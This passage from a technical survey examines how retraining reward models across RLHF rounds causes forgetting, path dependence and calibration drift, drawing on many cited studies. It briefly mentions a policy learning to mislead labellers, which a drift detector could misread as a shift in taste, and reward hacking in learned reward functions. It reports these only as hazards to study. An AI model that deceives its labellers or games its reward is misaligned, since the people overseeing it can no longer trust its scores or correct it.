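Another option is to freeze the old overseer and train a small module alongside it. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, tried this on reward models for robots. For each layer with weights $\psi_0$, they trained two narrow matrices whose product adjusts the layer's output:

$$h = \psi_0 x + \psi_B \psi_A x$$

$\psi_B$ starts at zero, so the new reward model initially gives the same scores as the old one. With a rank of 16, the module adds 8,192 weights to a 256-by-256 layer instead of changing all 65,536 existing ones.

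Marta and colleagues first trained each robot to do a task, then used a few dozen to a few hundred new preferences to teach it a style. When they fine-tuned the whole reward model on 200 preferences for closing a drawer from the right, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow set of situations and lost much of what it had learned about closing the drawer.

In a simulated button-pressing task with 200 new preferences, the robot's return on the original task was 1,044 with the added module, 1,035 with replay of the original preferences, and 210 with full fine-tuning. In 20 trials with a real four-legged robot that had to follow a person, the success rate was 65% with the module and 10% with full fine-tuning. Another method, SURF, which generates extra comparisons automatically, succeeded in 75% of trials but had near-collisions in 40%, compared with 10% for the module.

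The module limits learning as well as forgetting. On the simulated drawer task with 200 preferences, it kept more of the original return than full fine-tuning but scored clearly worse on the new style. Marta and colleagues warn that such modules may not be enough when a model needs large changes. The networks were also much smaller than typical language models.

Small modules don't prevent forgetting if the developer keeps retraining the same one. Bhandari and colleagues also trained only low-rank modules, but they carried the same module from the first objective to the second, and it forgot the first. A developer that added a new module each round would avoid overwriting the old ones, although each addition would still change the combined score. Removing the latest module would restore the previous overseer exactly.

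### Would reinforcement learning protect a critique model?

The training method may matter as well as the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning on given answers or *on-policy* reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced. When the models performed similarly on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability, even without a KL penalty.

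Models forgot more when fine-tuning produced a larger KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image experiment, so weight distance would be a poor warning sign of forgetting. On-policy training keeps the divergence small because it raises the probability of good answers that the model already gives. Supervised training can pull the model towards equally good answers that it would rarely have given.

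Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the advantage. On-policy training that used only correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while an offline method that included wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on how far training moved the model, regardless of the method used.

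A critique model writes text, so a developer can train it with on-policy reinforcement learning, as Li and colleagues did in ECHO. It may then keep its old skills better than one fine-tuned on another model's critiques. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested only models that perform tasks, and a critique model's inputs change as the model it oversees changes. Shen and colleagues also found that on-policy reinforcement learning can lose earlier successes even on a fixed set of prompts. In GRPO, a prompt gives no training signal if every sampled answer earns the same reward. So once a critique model always catches an old fault, more examples of it do nothing to preserve that skill, and updates on other faults can still damage it.

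The finding is harder to apply to an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number and learns from fixed labels instead of from its own samples. A developer could still penalise changes in the reward model's scores on a set of stored answers, but *RL's Razor* does not test this.

### When the old labels are wrong

An overseer should sometimes forget what it learned earlier, such as when the labelling rules change. Suppose a company first told labellers to prefer responses that refused medical questions, and later decided that the assistant should answer them with general information. If 3,000 old comparisons favour refusing and 1,000 new ones favour answering, a reward model that fits them all gives the answer a 25% chance of being preferred and scores the refusal 1.1 points higher. Replaying the old comparisons would keep reinforcing the old rule, and gradient projection would block the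 updates that the new rule requires.

Discarding all old data would also remove labels that remain correct. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, tested a more selective approach with a small network that chooses which language model's response to show each user. The network predicts the user's rating and tracks its uncertainty about each combination of features. Normally the uncertainty only shrinks as ratings arrive. In PEARL, a surprisingly wrong prediction increases it again:

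$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r - \hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

Here $g$ is the feature vector of the chosen response, $r$ and $\hat r$ are the actual and predicted ratings, $\eta$ sets the strength of the change, and the matrix $A^{-1}$ stores the uncertainty. The update lowers the network's confidence about responses with similar features without changing its confidence about unrelated ones. The system then tries more of the responses it is uncertain about and learns from the new ratings.

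The researchers used real ratings from 1,500 people but simulated a change of taste by reversing the ratings of half of them. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.641 with PEARL and 0.601 with a network that kept learning but always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. The best method that used a sliding window of recent data reached 0.560, and a network with no updates reached 0.541, about the same as random choice. Without the step that restores uncertainty, PEARL scored 0.616. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL did no better than the simpler network (0.681 against 0.684).

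These scores were measured after ten passes through the same interactions. After one pass, with half the users reversed, PEARL and the simpler network were statistically tied. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested a network that chooses among finished responses, which is much easier than training a policy against a reward model.

A company that changes its own rules doesn't need to infer the change from prediction errors. It can store each comparison with the version of the instructions the labeller followed, then relabel or delete the comparisons that a new rule affects. An automatic method is more useful when people's tastes shift without announcement, but it is risky during policy training because the policy may learn to mislead labellers. The overseer would then also mispredict their ratings, and a method like PEARL could treat the deception as a change in what people want.

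## How early rounds shape later overseers

A company can replay, relabel or delete old comparisons, but it has no labels for answers that its earlier policies never wrote. Two companies could therefore begin with the same base model, labellers and rules and still have different overseers after five rounds, because a chance difference in an early round made their policies develop differently. This is called *path dependence*, meaning that the final overseer depends on the order and history of the rounds as well as on the task.

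Early rounds affect a new overseer through inherited weights and inherited data. Suppose a company's first reward model happens to score short answers slightly too highly. By round three, the company's labellers have compared thousands of short answers and almost no long answers with tables. Retraining from the base model discards the old reward model's weights, but the new one still learns from comparisons of short answers, which provide no evidence about whether tables help the reader. Keeping only the latest comparisons doesn't solve this, because the latest answers come from a policy that learned to be brief through training with earlier reward models.

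### Training a new policy on an old reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model by the policy they trained with it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model still works for a policy that wasn't trained alongside it. They trained a reward model alongside one policy, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from random weights. They then measured both policies by the true reward.

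Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. In each of a run's 50 iterations, the policy trained on the current reward model. A program with access to the true reward then compared pairs of 50-step clips of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model trained on those comparisons. Every run used 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied only how much the policy trained between batches of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps per run to 8 million. For each amount, they did ten runs, froze the ten resulting reward models and trained five new policies on each.

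Training the original policy more between labels raised its true return but lowered the returns of new policies. A developer who judged reward models by the policies trained alongside them would have picked one of the worst for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the range of behaviour in the clips used to train the reward model. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed the robot running well, while in one with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. A new policy starts out bad, so it needs accurate scores for bad behaviour, and a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between good clips may not provide them. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't test whether adding bad clips to the 8-million-step data helped the new policies recover. The effect also didn't appear in a small grid world, where extra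 policy training left the new policies about as good as before.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of weights and data either, because the frozen reward model carried both. A follow-up could train another reward model from random weights on the same 2,000 saved comparisons. If new policies also failed with that model, the data would be the cause.

Poor data can be enough by themselves. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models once, on a fixed set of 52,326 comparisons, so there was no earlier reward model to inherit from. They then trained policies on the results:

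| Simulated task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons (%) | Policy's success with learned reward (%) | Policy's success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the feeding task, most examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between spoon and mouth, which keeps shrinking after the spoon passes the mouth. It therefore gave its highest scores for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons, so they couldn't reveal the mistake.

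This matters for language models because many developers restart the policy each round, which Wolf and colleagues found works best. Each new reward model must then guide a policy that starts far from the answers the reward model was trained on. The danger should be smaller than in HalfCheetah, since a restarted assistant already writes sensible text and a KL penalty can keep it near its starting point. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies kept improving from round to round.

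### Arbitrary scores where nobody looked

McKinney and colleagues use a second grid world to show more directly how a reward model behaves where it has little data. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid in half, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The original policies mostly stay there, so few comparisons involve the outer half, and the reward model's scores for it are close to arbitrary. In some runs, an outer cell scored higher than any inner cell. The original policy still did well because it seldom entered the outer half, but a new policy trained on the frozen scores could go straight to that cell.

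With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals over 20 random seeds, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The researchers then averaged five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the same comparisons. Every new policy now did at least as well as its original, while the original policies hardly changed. Averaging the networks' separate random errors had lowered the falsely high reward estimates.

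### Reward functions that passed the test

Other researchers have since frozen learned rewards and trained new policies on them, with better results. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill start from a reward function that a person has written and learn only a correction to it:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

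Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are a state, an action and the next state, and $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the handwritten reward. The correction $g_t$ is a neural network trained on all the preferences collected so far. Each preference compares a run of the current policy with a run of a fixed reference policy. Extra terms in the loss keep the correction near zero wherever the handwritten reward ranks a pair correctly. For other pairs, they push the correction to lower the score of the worse run instead of raising the score of the better one.

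New policies trained on the frozen, repaired rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. When trained for longer than the original policies, they did no worse in the traffic task and better in the pandemic task, but their performance eventually declined in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. If that advice is necessary, the repaired reward is dependable only about as far as earlier policies optimized it, which is a milder form of path dependence.

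Part of the robustness may come from the handwritten reward, which covers every state, including those no policy has visited. The reference policy may also help by adding the same kind of ordinary behaviour to every batch of comparisons. The retraining test, which used three seeds, doesn't show how much either contributed.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, widened coverage without more labels. In their method, REED, the reward network also learns to predict what state each action leads to, using everything the policy has experienced. They then froze the reward and trained a new policy on it. On a two-legged walker, the new policy usually did slightly worse than the one trained alongside the reward. On a four-legged robot, it matched the original policy with 200 labels and beat it with more. With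 an ordinary preference-trained reward, the new policy on the four-legged robot sometimes did better than the original and sometimes worse, so even an ordinary reward model can sometimes work for a new policy.

All of these tests used small networks and simulated labellers. They show that a reward model can depend on the policy it was trained alongside, but not how often this happens in large language models.

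### When the effect of an early round fades

The convergence theorem that Wolf and colleagues cite, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, also shows how quickly repeated retraining can erase its own history. With $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ again standing for the data that result from using an overseer with weights $\phi$, full retraining replaces $\phi$ with

$$G(\phi) = \arg\min_{\phi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\phi')\big]$$

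where $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$. The theorem has three numerical assumptions:

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the weights, so it curves upward by at least $\gamma$ in every direction.
- The loss is $\beta$-jointly smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the weights or the example.
- The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive: changing the weights by some distance moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

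For any two overseers $\phi$ and $\phi'$, one retraining then gives

$$\lVert G(\phi) - G(\phi') \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert \phi - \phi' \rVert$$

If the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, overseers with different histories get closer every round and converge to the same stable overseer. If it is 1 or more, the theorem no longer guarantees this, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never converges.

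A one-weight overseer shows both outcomes. Let $\phi$ be the number of points it awards for a confident tone. The higher $\phi$ is, the more confident the policy becomes, and suppose labellers then get used to confidence and rate it more highly, at $a + k\phi$ on average. With the loss $\tfrac12(y-\phi)^2$ for a rating $y$, the best fit is the average rating, so each retraining sets

$$\phi_{t+1} = a + k\,\phi_t$$

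Here $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = k$, so the factor is exactly $k$. In the table, two companies start at 0 and 4, and $a$ is 1 when $k = 0.5$ and $-0.4$ when $k = 1.2$. The stable value is 2 in both cases.

| Round | Factor 0.5: companies' weights | Gap | Factor 1.2: companies' weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 | -0.4 and 4.4 | 4.8 |
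| 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 1 | -0.88 and 4.88 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 1.75 and 2.25 | 0.5 | -1.46 and 5.46 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 1.88 and 2.13 | 0.25 | -2.15 and 6.15 | 8.29 |

With a factor of 1.2, the early difference keeps growing even though both companies retrain completely every round. Full training on a strongly convex loss reaches the same minimum from any starting weights, so earlier rounds affect later ones only through the data, and starting from fresh weights would not help.

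Data that don't respond to the policy weaken this loop. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share $\alpha$ of the data is independent of the model, the factor shrinks to $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If 40% of each round's ratings are for answers written by people, the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.72, and the gap after four rounds is about 1.1 instead of 8.3. The company has to keep adding such ratings to maintain that share, since a fixed stock becomes a smaller part of the total as new data accumulate.

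Small updates, as in co-training, carry the old weights forward. With $k = 0.5$ and a gradient step of 0.1, each update multiplies the gap by 0.95, so it takes about 14 updates to close as much of the gap as one full retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that single gradient steps also converge to the stable overseer, under a stricter limit on $\varepsilon$, so under strong convexity a warm start only makes the influence of the old weights fade more slowly.

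The theorem also assumes that an overseer produces the same data whenever the company uses it. A policy that keeps its weights between rounds breaks this assumption because its answers depend on every reward model it has trained against. Restarting the policy each round comes closer to satisfying the assumption, but accumulating data across rounds still breaks it because the training set then reflects several earlier overseers, not only the last.

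Convergence does not guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem with a strongly convex loss in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all available models when each is measured on the data it produces.

### Why neural networks give no such guarantee

A neural network does not meet the convexity condition, because many settings of its weights can fit the same comparisons about equally well. The starting weights affect which of these settings training reaches, so old weights can have a lasting effect even when training runs to completion, as Ash and Adams found with image classifiers.

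In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) recover part of the guarantee by comparing networks' predictions instead of their weights. Two networks that make the same predictions count as the same model even if their weights differ, which suits overseers because their predictions are what matter. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is for any network. If the data also respond weakly enough to changes in the predictions, repeated retraining converges to a small neighbourhood of one stable model, and the neighbourhood is smaller for a larger network that can fit the data better. Small networks trained on credit-scoring data, with simulated applicants who changed their details after a rejection, converged when the theory predicted they would.

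Language-model overseers are unlikely to meet the strong convexity condition. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss falls from 0.25 when two answers have equal scores to 0.007 when one leads by 5 points, so the loss isn't strongly convex unless something limits the scores.

The condition on the data is even harder to meet. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which becomes very large when outputs that were rare under one overseer become common under another. If the outputs under two overseers differed by 200 nats, a distance that some of Wolf and colleagues' policies exceeded, the $\chi^2$ divergence would be at least $e^{200}-1$, or about $10^{87}$. A less sensitive measure isn't enough, because Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case in which retraining alternates forever between two models when the data satisfy only a Wasserstein condition.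 The theorem also assumes that each retraining finds the best possible fit, which ordinary training of a large network can't guarantee.

### Same comparisons, different reward models

Even overseers trained from scratch on the same data differ from one another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

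The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models disagreed much more when choosing the best of 16 answers. Two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, at every size, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. The reward models' rankings of a policy's answers diverged further as the policy trained against one of them, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

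Chance in the first round could have a lasting effect on later overseers. The random seed affects which flaws the first reward model has, the policy adapts to those flaws, and labellers then compare the answers that result. Because seeds alone can make overseers differ, a researcher who claims path dependence has to show that overseers from two histories differ more than two overseers trained from scratch on the same history with different seeds.

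The base model also contributes errors. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed scored each other's top choices higher than reward models with other seeds did, so some of their mistakes evidently came from pretraining. A company that starts every round from the same base model brings those mistakes back. It would also probably gain less from averaging than McKinney and colleagues did in the grid world, where the five networks did not share a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, but even these failed when all the members made the same error.

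Switching to a different family of base models can change an overseer's values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten open reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference already existed in the pretrained models' word probabilities, and in the instruction-tuned versions it generally grew with model size.

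The researchers then trained their own reward models on both families with identical preference data and settings. The difference appeared again and was surprisingly persistent as they added more data. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a policy trained on ordinary conversations might show less of the effect. Still, a company that moves its overseer from one family to the other could change what the overseer rewards without changing any labels, and that change would affect the policy's answers that people label next.

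## Drift in scores and calibration

A new overseer can rank answers in the same order as the old one and still give them different scores. Suppose a company's assistant shows users only answers that score above 3. If the next reward model scores everything 2 points higher, users will start to see worse answers, although the company never changed its rule. *Calibration drift* is a change from round to round in what a given score or probability means. It causes problems when a developer uses a score by itself, as in a release threshold, or weighs it against something else, such as the KL penalty.

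### Right order, wrong probabilities

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the overseer scores the preferred answer higher. Calibration is how closely the probabilities implied by the scores match people's choices. When a calibrated reward model gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people choose that answer about 80% of the time.

The most common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, sort predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and calculate

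$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average predicted probability, and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share that turn out to be right.

Suppose a reward model is 90% confident on half of its comparisons but right on 75% of them. On the other half, it is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.075. Halving every score gap lowers the two confidences to 75% and 55%, and the ECE falls to 0.025. Ranking accuracy stays at 67.5% because no pair changes order.

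A low ECE doesn't prove that an overseer is useful. A reward model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for every comparison and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is 0.25, which shows that it does no better than guessing. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports a real example of the problem, in which reward models trained on noisier labels had lower calibration error. A developer should therefore track accuracy and calibration together.

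### Shifted and stretched scores

Preference training leaves the zero point of the scores undetermined, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that the extra term cancels whenever the model compares two answers to the same prompt:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

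The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so it is identical for $r$ and $r'$. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a preference probability of 0.73, as do scores of 5 and 4. But a threshold of 3 rejects both answers in the first case and accepts both in the second.

Such a shift doesn't change which policy is best under the KL-penalised objective, because it adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt. But it affects any method that compares scores across reward models. If a developer takes the lowest score from several rounds' reward models and one of them has a much lower zero point, almost every score will come from that model.

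Stretching the scores has a different effect. Doubling a gap of 1 raises the preference probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the loss does respond to scale. Policy training responds as well. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a 1-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds over its rival by 2.7, and a 2-point lead multiplies them by 7.4. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so it weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward even though the developer hasn't changed $\beta$. The usual form of GRPO avoids part of this problem by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation.

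Even a calibrated score is a questionable measure of how much better one answer is than another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a marginal improvement to a very good answer multiplies its probability by 10 under raw scores. The factor falls to 1.01 under the paper's transformed reward, which levels off above the score of a chosen reference answer. That fixed reference directly affects training, so a developer who retrains the reward model has to score the reference again.

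### How retraining moves the scores

Retraining a reward model from scratch can shift the zero point of its scores because each new model gets a new scoring head with random starting weights, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Training corrects the differences between answers' scores but doesn't push the scores back to the previous round's zero point. If scores rise by 3 points when the reward model is replaced in the middle of a PPO run, the value critic will underestimate them at first, and every answer will appear better than expected.

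A warm start begins with the old zero point and scale, but the loss doesn't keep them fixed. Updates that separate the scores of two answers also change weights that affect other prompts. Repeated training on the same comparisons tends to widen the gaps between scores, while training on harder or noisier comparisons tends to narrow them. A warm start may therefore drift more gradually than a fresh start, although no study in this literature seems to have measured the difference.

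Training can greatly change the spread of a judge's scores. *RewardVerse* (2026) trained a judge of generated videos whose original scores were bunched together. On 240 held-out examples, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.457 to 1.332. The new scores also agreed better with the correct ones, so the wider spread was an improvement, but any threshold set on the old scores would have needed changing.

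Switching to a newer model can have an even larger effect. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked successive versions of the same models to review the same research papers. With one version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Telling both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted barely helped, and they then accepted 92% and 12%. The test covered only about two dozen papers, and the newer model may be closer to the right standard. But a company that used the models' verdicts as a filter would still have had to reset the filter after the upgrade.

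The simplest way to realign scores is to keep a fixed set of reference outputs and score them with every new overseer. If their mean and standard deviation were $\mu_1$ and $s_1$ in round one and are $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ now, the adjusted score is

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = \mu_1 + \frac{s_1}{s_k}\big(r_k(x,y) - \mu_k\big)$$

Suppose the old overseer's scores for the reference outputs had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the new overseer's have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. Rescaling the new scores to match the old mean and standard deviation turns a 7 into a 3. But if the new scores are more spread out because the new overseer has learned to distinguish good answers from bad, shrinking the spread makes it underconfident. It is safer to use the reference outputs only to set the zero point and to choose the scale that best predicts held-out comparisons. People or an exact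 checker need to label those comparisons, since an overseer that labels its own data can remain consistent while its agreement with people falls.

A single correction can't remove shifts that differ between prompts. A developer could instead subtract the average score of some reference answers to each prompt, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this can discard useful information. They used six reward models to select the best 30% of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the mean rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected these differences, even though pairwise training doesn't require scores to do so.

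Absolute ratings are a better way to fix each prompt's zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average rating for each prompt as well as the differences between its answers. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by a model of the same size trained on the differences alone. Its ranking accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% against 76.1%, so a developer who compared only ranking accuracy would have chosen the worse model for this purpose.

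Thresholds can fail even when the overseer stays the same. Thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the answers in a later dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of this increase may be due to better answers rather than error. Realignment also can't undo changes in ranking. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained models with the same settings, the new models ordered 15% to 19% of the answer pairs differently. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends storing thresholds and normalisation rules with the version of the reward model they belong to. This at least makes such changes traceable.

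### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between two answers. Their 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an early and unusually detailed account of calibration during repeated retraining.

One study grouped held-out comparisons by score gap and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring answer. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons closely matched the Bradley-Terry prediction. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

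Bai and colleagues found that the model was less accurate when both answers scored highly, and that its accuracy fell further as they raised the minimum score. They suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. A calibrated model would also be less confident about similar answers, so lower accuracy alone does not show miscalibration. Testing for it requires comparing accuracy with predicted probability within each score range.

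Another experiment gives better evidence that high scores were unreliable. Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores for the policy agreed until it had trained on roughly 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher on average.

They ran roughly one round a week for about five weeks to get labels for high-scoring answers, and mixed each round's comparisons with the earlier ones. They also deployed several policies at once to offset the loss of variety that reinforcement learning causes in answers. This stage added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons.

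Bai and colleagues write that they retrained the models "from scratch on each iteration" and did not explore updating a single reward model. Their reward models were pretrained on language, then trained on comparisons built from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, and finally trained on human feedback. The paper doesn't specify where each restart began, but they are unlikely to have repeated language pretraining every week. They most likely started each time from a pretrained model and trained it on all the data collected so far. Because the paper has no continually updated reward model for comparison, it can't show whether retraining or updating gives better calibration.

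The final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the initial models, 70% from models that picked the best of several answers, and 67% from the regularly retrained policies. These figures imply that even a perfectly calibrated overseer's scores would change scale. If every pair in a group had the same score gap, 74% accuracy would correspond to a gap of 1.05 points and 67% to 0.71. As the policy improves and its answers become harder to tell apart, smaller gaps can be correct, and rescaling them to their old size would make the overseer overconfident.

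Newer comparisons improved the assistant. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models and another on an equally large mixture from all three stages, keeping all other settings the same. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

The scores still overestimated how much people would prefer the trained policies. Bai and colleagues converted them to Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess, at about 174 Elo points per reward point, and compared them with ratings based on crowdworkers' choices. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy added one reply to a conversation written by other models during training, whereas the competing models wrote all the replies in the crowdworkers' tests. Scoring the crowdworkers' actual conversations brought the predictions considerably closer to the crowdworkers' ratings.

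Bai and colleagues then used only which answer the reward model scored higher in each comparison, ignoring the size of the gap. This made little difference to the predicted ratings. Some of the remaining error was therefore in how the reward model ranked answers, and rescaling its scores would not have fixed that.

They also warn that absolute scores can't be compared across reward models. Before comparing models, they subtracted each one's mean score on several thousand held-out samples, though they acknowledge that different plots may have used different samples. Their KL coefficient was only 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats lowered the policy's reward by 0.1 points. With a penalty that small, changes in the scale of the scores would have had little effect on the balance between reward and penalty.

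### Process labels that age

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, often by predicting the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from that step. To get labels, developers have a policy finish the solution from that step many times and count the successes. Like a value critic's targets, these labels depend on the policy and go out of date as it changes.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that produced the labels, $\pi_2$ the policy now in use, and $q^{\pi}(c)$ the chance that policy $\pi$ succeeds from a partial solution $c$. Then

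$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \underbrace{r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{policy difference}}$$

Suppose the labelling policy finishes a partial solution correctly 30% of the time and the overseer predicts 35%. After three more rounds of training, the policy finishes it correctly 80% of the time. The overseer's prediction of 35% is now 45 points too low, because the policy has improved by 50 points and the overseer's original 5-point overestimate offsets some of that. An overseer that fit the old labels perfectly would predict 30% and be 50 points too low.

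Qiao and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a weaker policy uses the overseer. They trained a process reward model on an 8-billion-parameter model and had a 2-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution 16 times. The reward model's predictions were too high on average on a type of geometry problem from the training data, and by more on an unfamiliar benchmark, where model error probably contributed as well.

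The paper's remedy combines several scoring heads, giving more weight to those that seem reliable and those that give lower scores. It reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) on four benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186. However, if the policy being overseen has improved since labelling, as usually happens during training, lowering the scores would make the policy-difference error worse.

Outdated labels matter most when a developer uses the overseer's prediction as a probability. Park and colleagues use it to decide how many solutions to sample. A model that succeeds half the time needs 5 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct solution, while one that succeeds 20% of the time needs 14. If the overseer predicts 50% and the true rate is 20%, the developer will stop at 5 attempts and have only a 67% chance of a correct solution. Park and colleagues correct such predictions by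 replacing the scoring head and training it on completions from the model in use, leaving the rest of the overseer unchanged.

Old labels remain outdated whether the overseer is retrained from scratch or from its previous weights. Data accumulated over several rounds would mix the success rates of different policies. The developer can reuse the partial solutions but must have the current policy complete them again to update the labels. At 16 completions each, 10,000 partial solutions require 160,000 completions per round.

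New labels are not always better for judging whether a step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step can get a high label because the policy corrects the mistake later. As a policy gets better at correcting itself, its completions may become a worse test of individual steps.

### Recalibrating or refitting

Medical researchers have long studied how to update models that predict a patient's risk, because patients and treatments change. A hospital can leave the model's ranking alone and adjust its probabilities:

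$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

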